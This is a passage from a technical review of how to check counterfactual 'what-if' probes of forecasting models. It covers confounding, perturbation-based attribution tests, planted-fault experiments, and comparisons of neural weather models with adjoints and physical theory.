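Schulam and Saria state two assumptions under which an ordinary conditional prediction equals a counterfactual one. The first is *consistency*, which means that the outcome recorded for an action is the outcome the action would produce if someone chose it. This may fail if a hotel has only ever changed its listed price and the model is used to predict the effect of a coupon of the same value, because customers may respond differently to the coupon. The second is *no unmeasured confounders*, which means that the model's inputs include every common cause of the action and the outcome. For sequences of actions over time, the second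 assumption must hold at every step.

A forecaster also has to learn the relation correctly, which requires records in which the edited value occurs with other inputs similar to the current ones. The action must not change the inputs that the probe holds fixed, unless the user wants to leave out the part of the effect that passes through them. As Lucas showed, the relation must still hold after the action. *PDP and Causal Interpretation*, a textbook chapter on partial dependence plots, likewise lists both a good predictive model and knowledge of the causal structure as requirements for a causal interpretation.

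Schulam and Saria stress that statistical tests can't confirm their assumptions, so justifying them requires knowledge of the field. An experiment makes this much easier. If the hotel sets its prices at random for a while, demand no longer rises with price, so the second term of the slope formula becomes zero and the model learns the true effect of −1.

### Confounding in pre-trained forecasters

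Bai (2026), in *Forecasting Associations, Not Interventions*, proves that even an ideal forecaster trained on observed data gives the association rather than the effect, unless its inputs include the common causes and it uses them. Bai then tests four pre-trained forecasters on series in which raising X by 1 raises Y by 1, and a third series, Z, also affects Y. In one version of the history Z also drives X, and in the other X varies independently of Z. Bai makes the same edit to both versions. A model that estimates the effect should change its forecast by the same amount in both, so Bai uses the difference between the two changes, the *confounding gap*, to measure how much of the answer is association.

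With Z hidden, the average gap was 0.77 for Chronos-2 and 0.62 for TiRex-2, compared with a true effect of 1. In smaller tests, it was 0.57 for TabPFN-TS and 0.95 for TimesFM-2.5. The TabPFN-TS gap matched that of a regression on X and the previous value of Y. The other three models had larger gaps because their first forecast step already included the association that builds up over many steps.

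Giving a model Z's past values doesn't close the gap. The model must still forecast Z, and because higher X is associated with higher Z, raising X also raises its forecast of Z. Supplying Z's future values removes the gap for a regression but helped the pre-trained models much less. Chronos-2 retained 58% of the gap, TimesFM-2.5 88% and TabPFN-TS 89%, while TiRex-2's gap grew by 7%. The effect could be learned from the data, but the pre-trained models did not use the information properly.

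TimesFM-2.5 without its covariate component has a gap of zero because it doesn't use X, so a zero gap doesn't prove success. Bai also trained models further on simulated series in which someone sets X. The most practical version of this training cut the gap by 52% to 61% but raised ordinary forecast errors by 1% to 3%.

### Users who want a conditional forecast

Many users of a forecast don't need to know the effect of an action. A power company can't set the temperature and only wants to know how much electricity people will use if tomorrow is hotter. It needs the association between temperature and electricity use, including the effects of anything else that tends to come with hot days. The hotel can also use its slope of +1 to plan staffing, as long as it keeps setting prices by its usual rule. It needs to know the effect of changing its prices only when it considers breaking that rule.

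Ashok and colleagues describe scenario analysis as a conditional forecast for each assumed future. They call edits to covariates interventions only when those covariates cause the target, which their simulated data guarantee. Gu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) use causal language more loosely in *What if Tomorrow is the World Cup Final?*, where they call a forecast counterfactual if it combines a real history with a written description of a future that did not follow it. Such a future has no true outcome, so they score the forecast on its consistency with the history and the description. A forecast could score well by reproducing an association rather than a causal effect.

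What-if software can wrongly present an association as the result of an action. *Should you make your decisions on a WhIM?* (Echterhoff, Sen and colleagues, 2023) describes a tool that resamples past records to fit a scenario. In its example, cutting the share of power outages due to severe weather from 32% to 1% lowers the average repair time from 2,900 minutes to 2,490, which the tool displays as the potential benefit of the action. The lower average is correct for a set of past outages with few storms in it. But if sturdier power lines prevented mainly the short storm outages, the average repair time could rise. The paper reports errors of 2% to 9% when the method was tested on changes between half-year periods in company data, but those changes were not necessarily the result of a decision to invest.

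Someone looking for faults therefore has to establish which question the model is supposed to answer before judging its response. If the hotel wants a conditional forecast, it can get a rough reference response from its own records by comparing bookings in past weeks with higher and lower prices. If it wants the effect of a price rise, that comparison would make the misleading slope of +1 look correct, so the reference response has to come from an experiment or a credible adjustment for demand.

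## Experiments with planted faults and altered inputs

Researchers who build the training data can know in advance what a model uses, or what is wrong with it, and then check whether a test reveals it. Most experiments of this kind used classifiers of images, text or time series, and most evaluated attribution scores. They are still relevant to what-if probes of forecasters because the researchers altered inputs and reran the model, either to compute the scores or to check them.

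### Lost information or unfamiliar input

If someone blanks out part of an input and the prediction gets worse, there are two possible reasons. The model may have lost information that it needed, or it may be reacting badly to an input unlike any in its training data. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, separated the two by retraining. (The first author is Sara Hooker, not the Hooker of Hooker and Mentch.)

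They worked with ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs, and ResNet-50, a common image classifier at the time. ResNet-50 classified 76.68% of the original test photographs correctly. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels in each photograph with the average color, its accuracy fell to 0.5%. New networks that they trained from scratch on photographs with 90% of the pixels replaced reached 63.53%.

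The remaining pixels therefore held enough information for 63.53% accuracy. About 13 points of the 76-point fall came from lost information, and the other 63 came from the first network never having learned to handle blanked-out pixels.

Hooker and colleagues used the same procedure, which they call remove-and-retrain, to grade attribution methods. They removed the pixels that a method scored highest, retrained the network and measured how far accuracy fell. Several popular methods did no better than a random choice of pixels. However, *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) reports a persistent "blurriness bias" in these grades.

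Retraining also changes what the test measures, as a small experiment by Hooker and colleagues shows. They generated data with 16 features, of which only four were related to the label, while a common noise term affected all 16. They fitted a linear model and removed the 12 unrelated features first. Accuracy fell quickly without retraining, but with retraining it didn't fall until all 12 were gone. They conclude that the test without retraining wrongly makes the 12 features look important.

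For someone examining the fitted model, though, the early fall is probably correct. Suppose one input is signal plus noise, a second is the same noise alone, and the model subtracts the second from the first. The second input carries no information about the signal by itself, but raising it by 1 lowers the output by 1. The linear model could use the 12 unrelated features to cancel shared noise in the same way. A retrained model can do without them by balancing the other four features against each other. Because remove-and-retrain measures what the data contain, it can miss one trained model's dependence on these features, which a what-if probe would measure.

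### Training on incomplete inputs

Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, agree that when a single trained model's prediction changes after part of its input is replaced, the replacement caused the change. They object that, as with the covariate that was always 5, the response to an unfamiliar input can depend more on accidents of training, such as the network's random starting parameters, than on the data.

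Their remedy was to train the model on incomplete texts as well. For every text in the training data, they added a copy with the same label and a random 50% to 95% of the words removed. This raised the model's accuracy on texts with missing words by up to 22.9 points, but lowered its accuracy on complete texts by an average of 0.7 points across six datasets.

They also compared five ways of removing words from the input of an ordinarily trained model. The two best were replacing each removed word with a placeholder symbol and making the network ignore the word. Deleting the words or setting their numerical codes to zero was often worse. The fifth method used a generative model to fill each gap with plausible words and averaged the predictions over the different fillings. Its accuracy was regularly more than 10 points below the best method's.

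That last result is surprising, because generated words should make the text look more normal. Hase and colleagues use accuracy as a proxy for how familiar the altered texts are to the model, but a realistic replacement can also change the right answer. If "dull" replaces "moving" in a film review, the new sentence is ordinary, but the original label no longer fits it. The low accuracy therefore doesn't prove that generated replacements are unfamiliar to the model.

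Training on incomplete texts almost erased the differences between the other four methods. It also changed how important individual words appeared to be. Importance is often measured by removing the words an explanation selects and seeing how far the model's confidence falls. On a set of yes-or-no questions, removing the words found by the best search method lowered confidence by 73 points in ordinary models, but by only 48 points in models trained on incomplete texts. Some of the 73-point fall was probably a reaction to unfamiliar input, although the models trained on incomplete texts may also have learned to rely on more words at once.

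A forecasting team could do the same by training on history windows with missing hours. The outcome to predict stays the same because the model only receives less information about it. This doesn't work for an edit that raises tomorrow's temperature, because the training copy would need the demand that would have followed on a hotter day, which is again the missing reference response.

### The replacement value in a time series

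Removing a value from a series means replacing it with another, and no replacement is neutral in every case. Fel, Ducoffe and colleagues (2022), in *Don't Lie to Me! Robust and Efficient Explainability with Verified Perturbation Analysis*, point out that covering part of an image with gray has no effect where the image is already gray, so a test can underestimate the importance of that part. Setting solar output to zero at midnight would likewise change nothing. In other series a zero is a strong signal, and *Towards a Rigorous Evaluation of XAI Methods on Time Series* (2019) warns that it may indicate an anomaly. For example, a demand model may respond to an hour of zero use as it would to a power cut.

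The length of the edit also matters. *An Empirical Study of Explainable AI Techniques on Deep Learning Models* (2020) notes that replacing single time points doesn't test whether a model has learned relations over time. The study also replaces whole intervals with their mean.

*A Deep Dive into Perturbations as Evaluation Technique for Time Series XAI* (Schlegel and Keim, 2023) compared 16 ways of replacing values. For most datasets, none of them changed the predicted class of more than about 60% of the series, as reported in *Class-Dependent Perturbation Effects in Evaluating Time Series Attributions* (Baer, Grau and colleagues, 2025). Baer, Grau and colleagues suspect that classifiers associate some replacement values with a particular class. If a model has learned that flat stretches near zero mean "normal", writing zeros into a normal series may only make the model more confident that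 the series is normal.

Baer and colleagues tested six replacement methods, along with constants from −2 to 2, on four sets of real series. They used a score that Šimić and colleagues had brought to time series in 2022. It compares two runs of edits, one that replaces the time steps with the highest attribution scores first and one that starts with the lowest:

score = average confidence, lowest first − average confidence, highest first

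If the model's confidence in its original class averages 0.8 in the first case and 0.3 in the second, the score is 0.5, which suggests that the attribution method picked out steps that matter. Some replacement values disturb the model wherever they go, and the comparison cancels that part of the effect. Zeros and local averages often gave the highest scores, but the best choice depended on the network, even on the same data. On two of the datasets, random noise worked relatively well for one network, while zeros or local averages worked better for the other.

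With real series, nobody knows which time steps should score highest. In *Why Do Class-Dependent Evaluation Effects Occur with Time Series Feature Attributions?*, Baer, Grau and colleagues (2025) therefore generated series of 150 steps of random noise and added one feature to each: a level shift, a pulse, a sine wave or a rising trend. The two classes have the same feature, but in one class it is twice as strong or twice as long. Because they knew where the feature was, they could measure how well the attribution scores located it, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

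The table gives two of their results for feature occlusion, an attribution method that alters parts of the input and reruns the model. Both networks classified at least 94% of the test series correctly.

| Series and network | Strength of feature | Success in locating it | Replacement score with zeros | Replacement score with noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sine wave, ResNet | 1 | 0.308 | 0.561 | 0.334 |
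| Sine wave, ResNet | 2 | 0.681 | 0.231 | 0.229 |
| Trend, InceptionTime | 1 | 0.223 | 0.027 | 0.199 |
| Trend, InceptionTime | 2 | 0.348 | 0.627 | 0.273 |

For the sine waves, feature occlusion located the strong wave more than twice as well as the weak one, but the replacement score with zeros was more than twice as high for the weak one. For the weak trend, the attribution scores look almost worthless (0.027) or moderately good (0.199), depending on whether the replacement values are zeros or noise. Writing zeros over a strong trend may make it resemble a weak one and so change the predicted class, while a weak trend with zeros in it still looks weak. That can't be the whole explanation, because by the same reasoning the strong sine wave should have had the higher replacement score with zeros.

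The two measures disagreed on most of the eight datasets. Averaged over networks and attribution methods, success in locating the feature was higher for the class with the stronger or longer feature in seven datasets, but the replacement score was higher for the other class in six. The correlation between the measures ranged from −0.18 to 0.29.

Baer and colleagues acknowledge that a network may not need the whole planted feature. To detect a level shift, it might use only the edge where the level changes. Attribution scores that mark only the edge would then describe the network correctly but miss most of the feature. The replacement score may be closer to what the network reacts to, but it also depends on the replacement value the tester chose.

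Users of a forecasting model can see how much the choice of replacement value matters by repeating the probe with a different one. If replacing yesterday's peak with zero lowers the forecast by 20, and replacing it with the usual value for that hour lowers it by 3, most of the drop of 20 is a response to the zero. Sarpong and Commey recommend that anyone who publishes attribution scores state the reference values and the kind of alterations used to produce them, and the same advice suits what-if probes.

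### Whether explanations reveal a planted fault

The experiments so far concern what a model uses. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) went further by creating faulty image classifiers to see whether attribution scores would expose the faults. For images, these scores form a map that highlights the pixels that most influence the prediction.

| Planted fault | What the attribution maps showed |
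|---|---|
| Every bird in the training data has a sky background and every dog a bamboo forest | The maps highlighted the background |
| 10% of the training labels are wrong | Maps for mislabeled pictures looked much like maps from a model with the correct labels |
| Some of the network's trained parameters go back to random values | Maps from several methods barely changed when the upper layers lost their training |
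| The pictures come from a different dataset than the training data | Maps often looked similar to those from a suitable model |

Only the background fault was clearly visible. Adebayo and colleagues confirmed the fault by giving the network backgrounds without animals, and the network sorted 97% of them correctly into "bird" and "dog" backgrounds. In a study with 54 participants, people rejected the models with the other three faults, but mainly because the predicted labels were wrong. They were much less sure about the background fault, where the map was the main clue.

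The second set of experiments tested what happens when the user doesn't know what to look for. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, trained networks on hand X-rays, knee X-rays and photographs of dogs. They added a signal, either a hospital tag, stripes or a blurred background, to the training pictures of one class. In one case, every hand X-ray of a child before puberty carried the tag, so a network could estimate bone age by finding the tag.

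To establish which networks relied on the signal, they used what amounts to a what-if probe:

1. Take pictures that lack the signal and that the network does not assign to the chosen class.
2. Add the signal to each one and rerun the network.
3. Count the share of pictures that move into the chosen class.

A network counted as faulty if the share was above 85%, and as normal if it was below 10% for every signal and class. The reference response is zero, as in the tests with faulty sensors, because a tag in the corner of an X-ray doesn't change the age of the bones.

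The explanations did less well. For X-rays with the tag, attribution maps from faulty networks highlighted it, and their similarity to the ideal map was 0.65 to 0.81 for bone age. But maps from normal networks, which did not use the tag, also resembled the ideal map (0.46 to 0.61), so a user could easily have judged a normal network faulty. When the X-rays had no tag, the maps showed no clear sign of a fault. No attribution method reliably revealed the blur, even when the researchers knew about it.

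Adebayo and colleagues then asked 200 people whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier, on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). Among those who had not been warned about planted signals, the median rating for a faulty model was 3 with each of three kinds of explanation and 4 with no explanation, so none of the explanations led to a clear rejection. Among those who had been warned, the median fell to 2 with only one kind of explanation, which measures how much a model depends on a concept that the user names in advance, such as stripes.

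The researchers' direct edit worked as a probe because they had planted the tag and knew to add it. They didn't ask participants to look for the fault by editing pictures. An engineer who has never thought about hospital tags is unlikely to paste one onto an X-ray, just as a doctor might not think to test the pneumonia networks for pregnancy. The experiments show that a direct edit can confirm a suspicion much more clearly than an attribution map can, but not how people would come to suspect the right fault.

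Adebayo and colleagues say it is unclear whether their findings extend to time series. Qiu and colleagues note that a biased model can look harmless when its test inputs differ from real data. So if a developer had a reason to hide a model's faults, finding no problems with unrealistic edits is weak evidence that the model is sound.

### A proof in favor of direct edits

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, provide the best argument for running a what-if probe instead of computing attribution scores. Their theorem covers methods with two properties:

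- *Completeness* means that the scores of all features add up to the prediction minus the average prediction for a set of baseline inputs.
- *Linearity* means that if the model simply adds up separate functions of each feature, every feature gets the score it would get if its function were the whole model.

Two of the most widely used methods, SHAP (based on Shapley values) and Integrated Gradients, have both properties.

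A model with a single covariate shows the problem. Let the baseline value be 0 and the current value 5. With only one feature, completeness leaves no choice about its score, which must be f(5) − f(0). Now compare two models:

| Model | f(0) | f(5) | Attribution score | f(6) | Forecast change from 5 to 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rises by 2 per unit throughout | 0 | 10 | +10 | 12 | +2 |
| Rises by 3 per unit up to 4, then falls by 2 per unit | 0 | 10 | +10 | 8 | −2 |

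The covariate scores +10 in both models, but raising it increases the first model's forecast and lowers the second's. A user who takes a positive score to mean "more of this raises the forecast" will be wrong about the second model. The score covers the whole change from 0 to 5, whereas the user wants to know what happens near 5. One rerun with the covariate at 6 shows which way the forecast moves.

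Bilodeau and colleagues prove that this can happen for any example, feature and pair of local behaviors, as long as the models are flexible enough to include such bent lines, as neural networks usually are. If a rule uses only the attribution score and is guaranteed to flag a falling forecast at least 90% of the time, it will also flag some model's rising forecast at least 90% of the time. Flagging at random 90% of the time, without using the score, would do as well.

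This is a worst-case result, and real models might be better behaved. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also worked out an average for a family of simple curves, and found that the sign of the score pointed the wrong way between a quarter and half of the time. They then trained ten neural networks on each of eight standard datasets, five of tables and three of images, and asked two questions about individual features:

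- Does raising this feature increase the output, compared with lowering it?
- Does the output respond to this feature more than it responds to most others?

SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed about as well as guessing in almost every experiment. Simpler methods that use only the model's behavior near the input, such as the gradient, did much better on some of the tabular datasets but no better than guessing on images.

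The researchers determined the right answers by making 20 copies of each example, moving one feature up or down by as much as 10% of its range, and rerunning the network. Because these answers came from what-if probes, the experiments couldn't have shown a probe to be wrong. Using probes this way is fair because both questions are about how the network responds, not how the world does.

For forecasting, the argument covers questions such as "Would a higher price raise or lower this model's sales forecast?" and "Does the forecast respond to price at all?" The gradient is enough to answer such questions for a very small change, and the attribution methods also give the right answer if the model is linear. Some users instead want to know how the difference between this forecast and a typical one divides among the inputs, which a single what-if probe doesn't show.

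### The number of runs

One rerun shows what happens for one edit, but showing that a model ignores an input takes more, since the forecast might respond at a value that nobody tried. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate how many random edits are enough. They assume a limit L on how steeply the output can change, because otherwise a narrow spike could hide between any two test values. If a response of at least ε occurs somewhere within a distance δ of the current value, the chance that n random edits reveal it is at least

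1 − (1 − 2ε / (L × δ))ⁿ

With L = 1, a response of 0.01 and a range of 0.05, the fraction 2ε / (L × δ) is 0.4. The probability of detecting the response with five edits is then at least 1 − 0.6⁵, or about 92%. The test never flags a model that ignores the input, because its output is the same every time.

When the response depends on several inputs together, the number of runs needed to find it grows exponentially with the number of inputs. For ten inputs, such as ten pixels of a watermark, the same settings require roughly 20,000 runs to find the response with a probability above 90%. Bilodeau and colleagues show that no method can do much better in the worst case. An exhaustive search of this kind over a window of 168 hourly values would require far too many runs to be practical.

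The user has to decide which inputs to edit together, for instance by raising demand for a whole morning instead of searching over every combination of hours. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) also supports grouping. It proves that attribution scores for individual features can fail even on very simple functions with a single group of correlated features, and that scores for whole groups can avoid this failure. Neighboring hours of demand form such a group, but choosing groups in advance again relies on the user's idea of where a fault might be.

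## Weather and fluid models checked against known physics

The planted X-ray tag had a known reference response of zero, but for most edits to a sales or demand model's inputs, nobody can work out the correct change. A reference response is easier to get for air and water because physicists know the equations that govern their motion. A simulator solves those equations step by step, and anyone with enough computing power can run it from both the original starting state and an edited one. The difference between the two runs is a reference response for a learned model given the same edit.

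Physics can also help check a forecast without a simulator. For example, warm air takes up more room than cold air, so warming a layer of air should push up the air above it. If the model forecasts that the air above will sink instead, the forecast is suspect.

The models in this section take a snapshot of the whole system, such as the temperature, wind and moisture at every point on a grid, and forecast the next snapshot. Some take two successive snapshots. To forecast further ahead, they use their own forecast as the next input. Most of the edits below change the starting snapshot, which is equivalent to editing a short history window.

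### How an adjoint finds every sensitivity in one pass

A weather simulator has millions of input values, and editing them one at a time would take millions of runs. An *adjoint* is a companion program that avoids this by working backward from one chosen output, tracing step by step how much each earlier value contributed to it.

A small example shows the idea. Three towns, A, B and C, lie in a row, and the wind blows from A toward C. At each step, B's new temperature is half its own old temperature plus half of A's, and C's is half its own plus half of B's. To find what determines C's temperature after two steps, work backward:

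- At the end, the sensitivity is 1 to C and 0 to the other towns.
- One step earlier, it is 0.5 to C and 0.5 to B.
- Two steps earlier, it is 0.25 to C, 0.5 to B and 0.25 to A.

One backward pass gives all three sensitivities, whereas what-if probing would need a baseline run and three runs with edited inputs. The sensitivity moves upstream because some of the air that ends up at C starts at A and B.

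Meteorologists use such maps to decide where extra measurements would most improve a forecast, and to search for starting conditions that would have removed a forecast error. However, an adjoint is hard to write for a complicated simulator, and the gradient it gives describes small edits well but becomes unreliable for large edits and long forecasts.

Neural networks don't need a separate adjoint, because the software that trains them already calculates gradients backward through the network. Higgs (2026) notes that this technique, which machine-learning researchers use to explain predictions, is closely related to the adjoint methods of weather forecasting. But the gradient describes only the network. Comparing it with a simulator's adjoint shows whether the network responds to small input changes as the simulated fluid does.

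### Four accurate models of convection

Chen, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity Fidelity Reveals Physical Dependencies Beyond Forecast Accuracy in Deep-Learning Earth-System Models*, made this comparison under nearly ideal conditions. (This is Qi Chen, not the Chen who compared marginal and conditional attribution scores.) They simulated a two-dimensional fluid that circulates between a hot plate below and a cold plate above, as warm plumes rise and cold ones sink. They ran the simulator from 70 slightly different random starts, used 50 of the runs to train four neural networks, and kept the other 20 for testing.

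The four networks had different designs but shared the same data, training objective and optimizer. Each learned to forecast one short step ahead and then used its own forecasts as input for 100 steps. All four did well, with an average relative error (the size of the error divided by the size of the true field) that stayed below about 0.12 throughout. The best network, IFactFormer-RB, stayed below 0.06.

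Chen and colleagues then chose a small target region and asked how its average temperature after 20 steps depended on the earlier temperatures and velocities. They used the simulator's adjoint to get the reference sensitivities. At early times, these showed a long band of sensitivity away from the target, along the edge of a plume that later drifted into the target.

They scored each network's sensitivities in two ways. The relative error is the size of the difference from the reference, divided by the size of the reference. The cosine similarity compares the patterns regardless of overall size. It is 1 for the same pattern, 0 for unrelated patterns and −1 for opposite ones.

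In the three-town example, the reference sensitivities are 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25. A model that just repeats C's current temperature has sensitivities of 0, 0 and 1, which gives a relative error of 1.53 and a cosine similarity of 0.41. A model that ignored all three temperatures would have a relative error of exactly 1.

| Network | Rank in forecast accuracy | Mean relative error of sensitivities | Mean cosine similarity |
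|---|---|---|---|
| IFactFormer-RB | 1 | about 0.6 | about 0.8 |
| Swin Transformer | 2 | about 2 | about 0.3 |
| AFNO | 3 | about 1.4 | about 0.5 |
| FNO | 4 | about 2 | about 0.3 |

The Swin Transformer was the second most accurate forecaster, but its sensitivities matched the reference no better than those of the least accurate one. They appeared as scattered patches of both signs, whereas the adjoint sensitivities formed a continuous band of mostly one sign. Three of the four networks had mean relative errors above 1, so by that measure a map of zeros would have matched the reference better.

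The three towns show how an accurate forecaster can respond so badly to a changed input. If A, B and C start at 20, 20.2 and 20.4 degrees, the correct forecast for C is 20.2. The model that repeats C's temperature forecasts 20.4, an error of about 1%. If A is 4 degrees warmer, the correct forecast rises by 1 degree, but the model's forecast doesn't change. Neighboring towns usually have similar temperatures, so a model can forecast well without learning which one matters. Chen and colleagues likewise argue that training rewards accurate forecasts and constrains the gradient only indirectly. They hypothesize that some network designs preserve local pathways better than others, but they didn't test the design features separately.

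Chen and colleagues also made edits of various sizes and reran both the simulator and the networks. Each network responded much as its own gradient predicted. At every size, IFactFormer-RB was best, followed by AFNO, FNO and the Swin Transformer. The Swin Transformer ranked second in forecast accuracy, so accuracy was not a reliable guide to choosing a network for what-if probes. The errors also matter to forecasters who estimate uncertainty by running a model from many slightly different starting conditions, because a network that responds wrongly to small differences will give the wrong spread of forecasts.

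Chen and colleagues also used a simpler physical check, comparing the total heat that the fluid carried from the hot plate to the cold one. The Swin Transformer eventually did worse than AFNO on this measure, which suggested a problem, but a single total can't show which inputs the network handles wrongly.

This is unusually clean evidence that a model can forecast accurately and still be wrong about how the forecast changes when its inputs change. The adjoint belongs to the same simulator that produced the training data, so differences in resolution, variables or starting conditions can't explain the mismatch. But the fluid was idealized and two-dimensional, and the gap may be larger or smaller for models of real weather.

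### El Niño, where there is no reference

Most real systems have no matching adjoint. Chen and colleagues studied one such case using CTEFNet, a network that forecasts El Niño, the recurring warming of the tropical Pacific. The network takes 12 months of nine ocean and atmosphere variables and forecasts an index of Pacific sea temperature for the next 24 months, with useful skill up to about 20 months ahead. The researchers calculated the network's sensitivities for 11 El Niño events between 1980 and 2021, averaged them, and applied three indirect checks.

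They first tested whether the pattern held across events. They kept only the grid points where the average sensitivity was statistically distinguishable from zero, and repeated the calculation leaving out each of the strongest events in turn. The main structures remained. One unusual event is therefore unlikely to have produced the pattern, but a mistake the network learned in training would also recur from event to event.

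For the second check, they edited sea temperature and wind in three ocean regions and reran the network. The forecasts changed about as much as the gradients predicted, which confirms that the gradients describe how CTEFNet responds to edits of realistic size. The check can't show that CTEFNet is right, because all four convection networks passed the same kind of check, including the three whose sensitivities were badly wrong.

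In the third check, the only one that concerned the ocean itself, Chen and colleagues compared the pattern with what oceanographers know about how El Niño develops. About nine months ahead, warmer water in the eastern Pacific and stronger westerly winds both raised the forecast. That fits the established explanation that warming weakens the trade winds, and weaker trade winds let more warm water flow east. Warmer water in the tropical North Atlantic lowered the forecast, which is consistent with a more remote connection that earlier research had proposed.

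This comparison would probably have ruled out a map as fragmented as the Swin Transformer's, but it would not have ruled out one with the right shape and sensitivities twice as large as they should be, because the established account gives directions and timing but not exact sizes. The network could also have learned some of these links as associations, which would look the same on the map. Chen and colleagues describe the result as consistent with known dynamics, not as direct validation.

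### Cyclone Xynthia

For at least one real storm, a neural weather model's sensitivities to its starting conditions have been compared with those from the adjoint of a physics-based model, although the two models were not a matched pair. An earlier study had used the adjoint to find which starting conditions most affected the winds of Cyclone Xynthia, which struck western Europe in February 2010, over the Bay of Biscay 36 hours later. Baño-Medina, Sengupta and colleagues (2025), in *Are AI weather models learning atmospheric physics?*, calculated the same kind of sensitivities for a neural network called SFNO and compared the two sets of maps.

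The maps looked very similar. Both showed that the storm's winds depended heavily on a narrow strand of moist air stretching from west of the Azores toward Portugal, and both had an S-shaped pattern of sensitivity to the north–south wind off the Portuguese coast. SFNO's maps were coarser and had lower peaks. When Baño-Medina and colleagues forecast further ahead, the sensitive areas moved west, as they should when the prevailing wind carries disturbances east.

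They then reran SFNO with edited starting conditions. Adding the sensitive pattern strengthened the winds, and subtracting it weakened them by a similar amount. CW3E (2025), the research center behind the study, says SFNO's response closely resembles the physics-based model's when the edits are about as large as the usual uncertainty in starting conditions.

The map showed that SFNO's forecast of low-level winds was sensitive to conditions high in the atmosphere. Baño-Medina and colleagues know of no physical reason for such a link and suggest that the network may have learned a false correlation. Developers hope to find faults of this kind, but the researchers could recognize this one only because they knew what the physics allows.

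They call the comparison purely qualitative. The two models started from different data, had different grids and didn't share all their variables. SFNO uses relative humidity, for example, while the physics-based model uses specific humidity. Chen and colleagues object to such comparisons because a mismatch could come from any of these differences and not from a fault in the network. The differences also make it hard to say how good a match is. Nobody calculated a cosine similarity for Xynthia, so we can't tell whether SFNO would score closer to 0.8 or 0.5.

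Xynthia was also in SFNO's training data. Baño-Medina and colleagues reply that it made up only 0.01% of the training samples and that they were testing learned relations, not forecast skill. That is reasonable, but one storm is a small sample. *Assimilating Observed Surface Pressure into ML Weather Prediction Models* (2024) mentions a less favorable study of two other models, GraphCast and NeuralGCM, which found unphysical sensitivities, particularly in vertical cross-sections.

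### Large edits to Pangu-Weather

In *Dynamical Tests of a Deep-Learning Weather Prediction Model*, Hakim and Masanam (2023) gave Pangu-Weather inputs unlike anything in its training data and checked whether the results agreed with textbook meteorology. Pangu-Weather was one of the first neural networks to match the best physics-based forecasts. It was trained on ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that combines observations with a physics-based model.

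Hakim and Masanam started from the average winter or summer atmosphere, which is smoother than the weather on any real day. Pangu-Weather wouldn't leave this average state alone, so they subtracted its drift at every step:

new state = forecast from current state − (forecast from average state − average state)

Subtracting the average state from both sides shows what this achieves:

new departure from average = forecast from current state − forecast from average state

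The right side is a forecast change, with the average atmosphere as the baseline. Without an edit, the departure from this baseline stays at zero, so any departure that develops comes from the edit.

They expected a local edit to produce an immediate response all over the globe, since nothing in the training prevented it. In all four experiments, the disturbance instead spread outward at a plausible speed:

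- *Tropical heating.* They added 0.1 degrees a day to the air over a stretch of the tropics. Over 20 days, a chain of high- and low-pressure areas grew downstream, as in classic studies of such heating.
- *A winter storm.* They placed a dip in the upper-level pressure pattern over the western North Pacific. A surface storm formed to its east within two days, and further storms followed. The same edit in summer produced much weaker storms.
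- *A sudden pressure low.* They lowered the height of one pressure surface by 100 meters and left the wind, temperature and every other level unedited.
- *Hurricanes.* They added low-pressure areas of different strengths to the summer Atlantic. Those weaker than about 5 hectopascals died out, while stronger ones intensified and took a familiar path northwest. When the researchers removed all the moisture from the air, even a strong one decayed.

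The third experiment is the most severe test because wind and pressure are tightly linked outside the tropics. The wind there normally blows along lines of equal height, so a deep low without matching winds is very unlike the training data. Pangu-Weather's forecast was still physically sensible. After one hour, air was flowing into the low at about 5 meters per second. After three hours, the wind had reached about 10 meters per second and was turning clockwise, as expected from the Earth's rotation in the northern hemisphere. By six hours, it was blowing almost along the height lines, and the low had filled from −100 to −58 meters. At the equator, where the effect of rotation vanishes, the wind turned much more slowly.

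This is good evidence that a learned model can respond sensibly to an input far from its training data. But Hakim and Masanam chose the experiments subjectively. They also compared the results with a general description of how such disturbances behave and did not run the same experiments in a physics-based model, so they could not have detected a storm that grew 30% too fast. They describe the results as qualitatively, if not quantitatively, consistent with theory.

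Judging simulations by appearance can also miss faults. Rice University's *AI weather models show promise for hurricane forecasts* describes AI-simulated hurricanes whose winds looked convincing but departed from the balance between wind and pressure that holds in mature storms, especially near the center.

### Tiny edits to the same model

Selz and Craig (2023), in *Can Artificial Intelligence-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?*, probed Pangu-Weather with much smaller edits and found that it clearly failed to reproduce the butterfly effect. In this effect, tiny disturbances grow rapidly, mainly in storm clouds, until they alter the weather everywhere. This limits useful forecasts to about two weeks, however good the measurements.

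Selz and Craig made two sets of five slightly different versions of the weather on June 26, 2021. In the first set, the differences were as large as the real uncertainty about the state of the atmosphere. In the second, they were 1,000 times smaller. They ran both sets through Pangu-Weather and through ICON, a physics-based model, and measured how far the five wind forecasts in each set drifted apart. Their measure squares the differences, so the second set began with a millionth of the first set's spread.

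When the starting conditions differed by realistic amounts, the two models roughly agreed. After three days, Pangu-Weather's spread was about half of ICON's, and the forecasts differed in broadly similar places. When the differences were tiny, ICON's spread grew sharply within hours, whereas Pangu-Weather's grew only 3.1-fold in three days, about as slowly as it had with realistic differences. By then, Pangu-Weather's spread was about 100,000 times too small. If its behavior were correct, better measurements could extend weather forecasts without limit.

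An ordinary accuracy test did not reveal this. Both models had three-day wind errors between 4.6 and 4.9 meters per second, with Pangu-Weather's slightly lower.

The reference here is also a simulation, because observing the butterfly effect directly would require a second Earth that differed from ours by one small disturbance. ICON's results also depend on its resolution. Its three-day spread on a coarse grid was about a quarter of that on a fine one. But a factor of four is far smaller than a factor of 100,000, so uncertainty about the reference can't account for Pangu-Weather's discrepancy.

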